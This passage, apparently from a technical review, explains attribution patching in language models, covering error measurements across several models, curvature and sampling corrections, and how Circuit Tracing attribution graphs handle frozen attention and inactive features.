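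Hanna and colleagues instead averaged gradients at five points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. They tested this on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections between its components. For matching verbs to subjects, the single gradient missed an essential connection into the first MLP layer, and its circuits of 100 and 200 connections contained no complete path from input to output. Averaging avoided this problem. On the John-and-Mary task, averaging didn't help. Both versions levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real replacements exceeded 80%.

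More recent work measures the error on larger models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which for a single number is half the curvature times the squared difference. They can also split the replacement into five smaller steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

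| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the name task in most models but hardly helps on the factual task. The tasks also use different references, since the second prompt swaps a name in the name task but contains a random token in the factual one. A random token may move activations further, which would make any estimate from local slopes worse. The choice of reference can't be the whole explanation, because a year-comparison task also used random tokens and had an error of only 19.5% on Llama-3.1-8B before correction.

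Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the replacement, rather than to the curvature of the unit itself. This may explain why *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the estimates about as inaccurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without the rescaling step. The result was surprising because Nanda had blamed that step for much of the trouble with the residual stream.

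A few real replacements can also correct the rest of the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many errors have the same sign. They measured a sample of neurons exactly and added the sample's median error to the estimates for the unmeasured ones. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to check only the largest estimates.

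Attribution patching can work well on one model and poorly on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the method's estimates were practically uncorrelated with the real effects (r = 0.089). It predicted that changing directions in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the real effect was negative.

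### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply the product between pairs of features. They train a set of sparse features to imitate a language model's MLP layers, using up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which only about a hundred are active per token. They then draw a graph for one prompt, in which the connection from feature s to feature t has the weight

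A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the slope of t's input with respect to it. This is gradient times activation, with t's input as the score and zero as the reference.

The connection weights are complete, meaning that the weights into a feature add up exactly to its input. A single gradient can't usually guarantee this, but Ameisen and colleagues make everything between two features linear by holding the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had on the prompt. For a prompt that introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph traces the acronym "DAG" back to features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

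Holding attention fixed also limits what the comparison can explain. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues with "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Switching a feature off in the real model could change the attention weights too, so Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by altering features in the model and rerunning it. The graphs predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers after the altered feature, but much worse many layers after it.

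The zero reference also leaves out every inactive feature, because a feature with zero activation has outgoing weights of zero. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for drawing these graphs, likewise computes the effects of only non-zero features. Anthropic announced the release of such tools for open-weight models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

Inactive features can be central to an explanation, like unit b in the example with John and Mary. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off and therefore missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking for features that were active in at least one of the two. They expect such pairs of prompts to be key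 to many future analyses.
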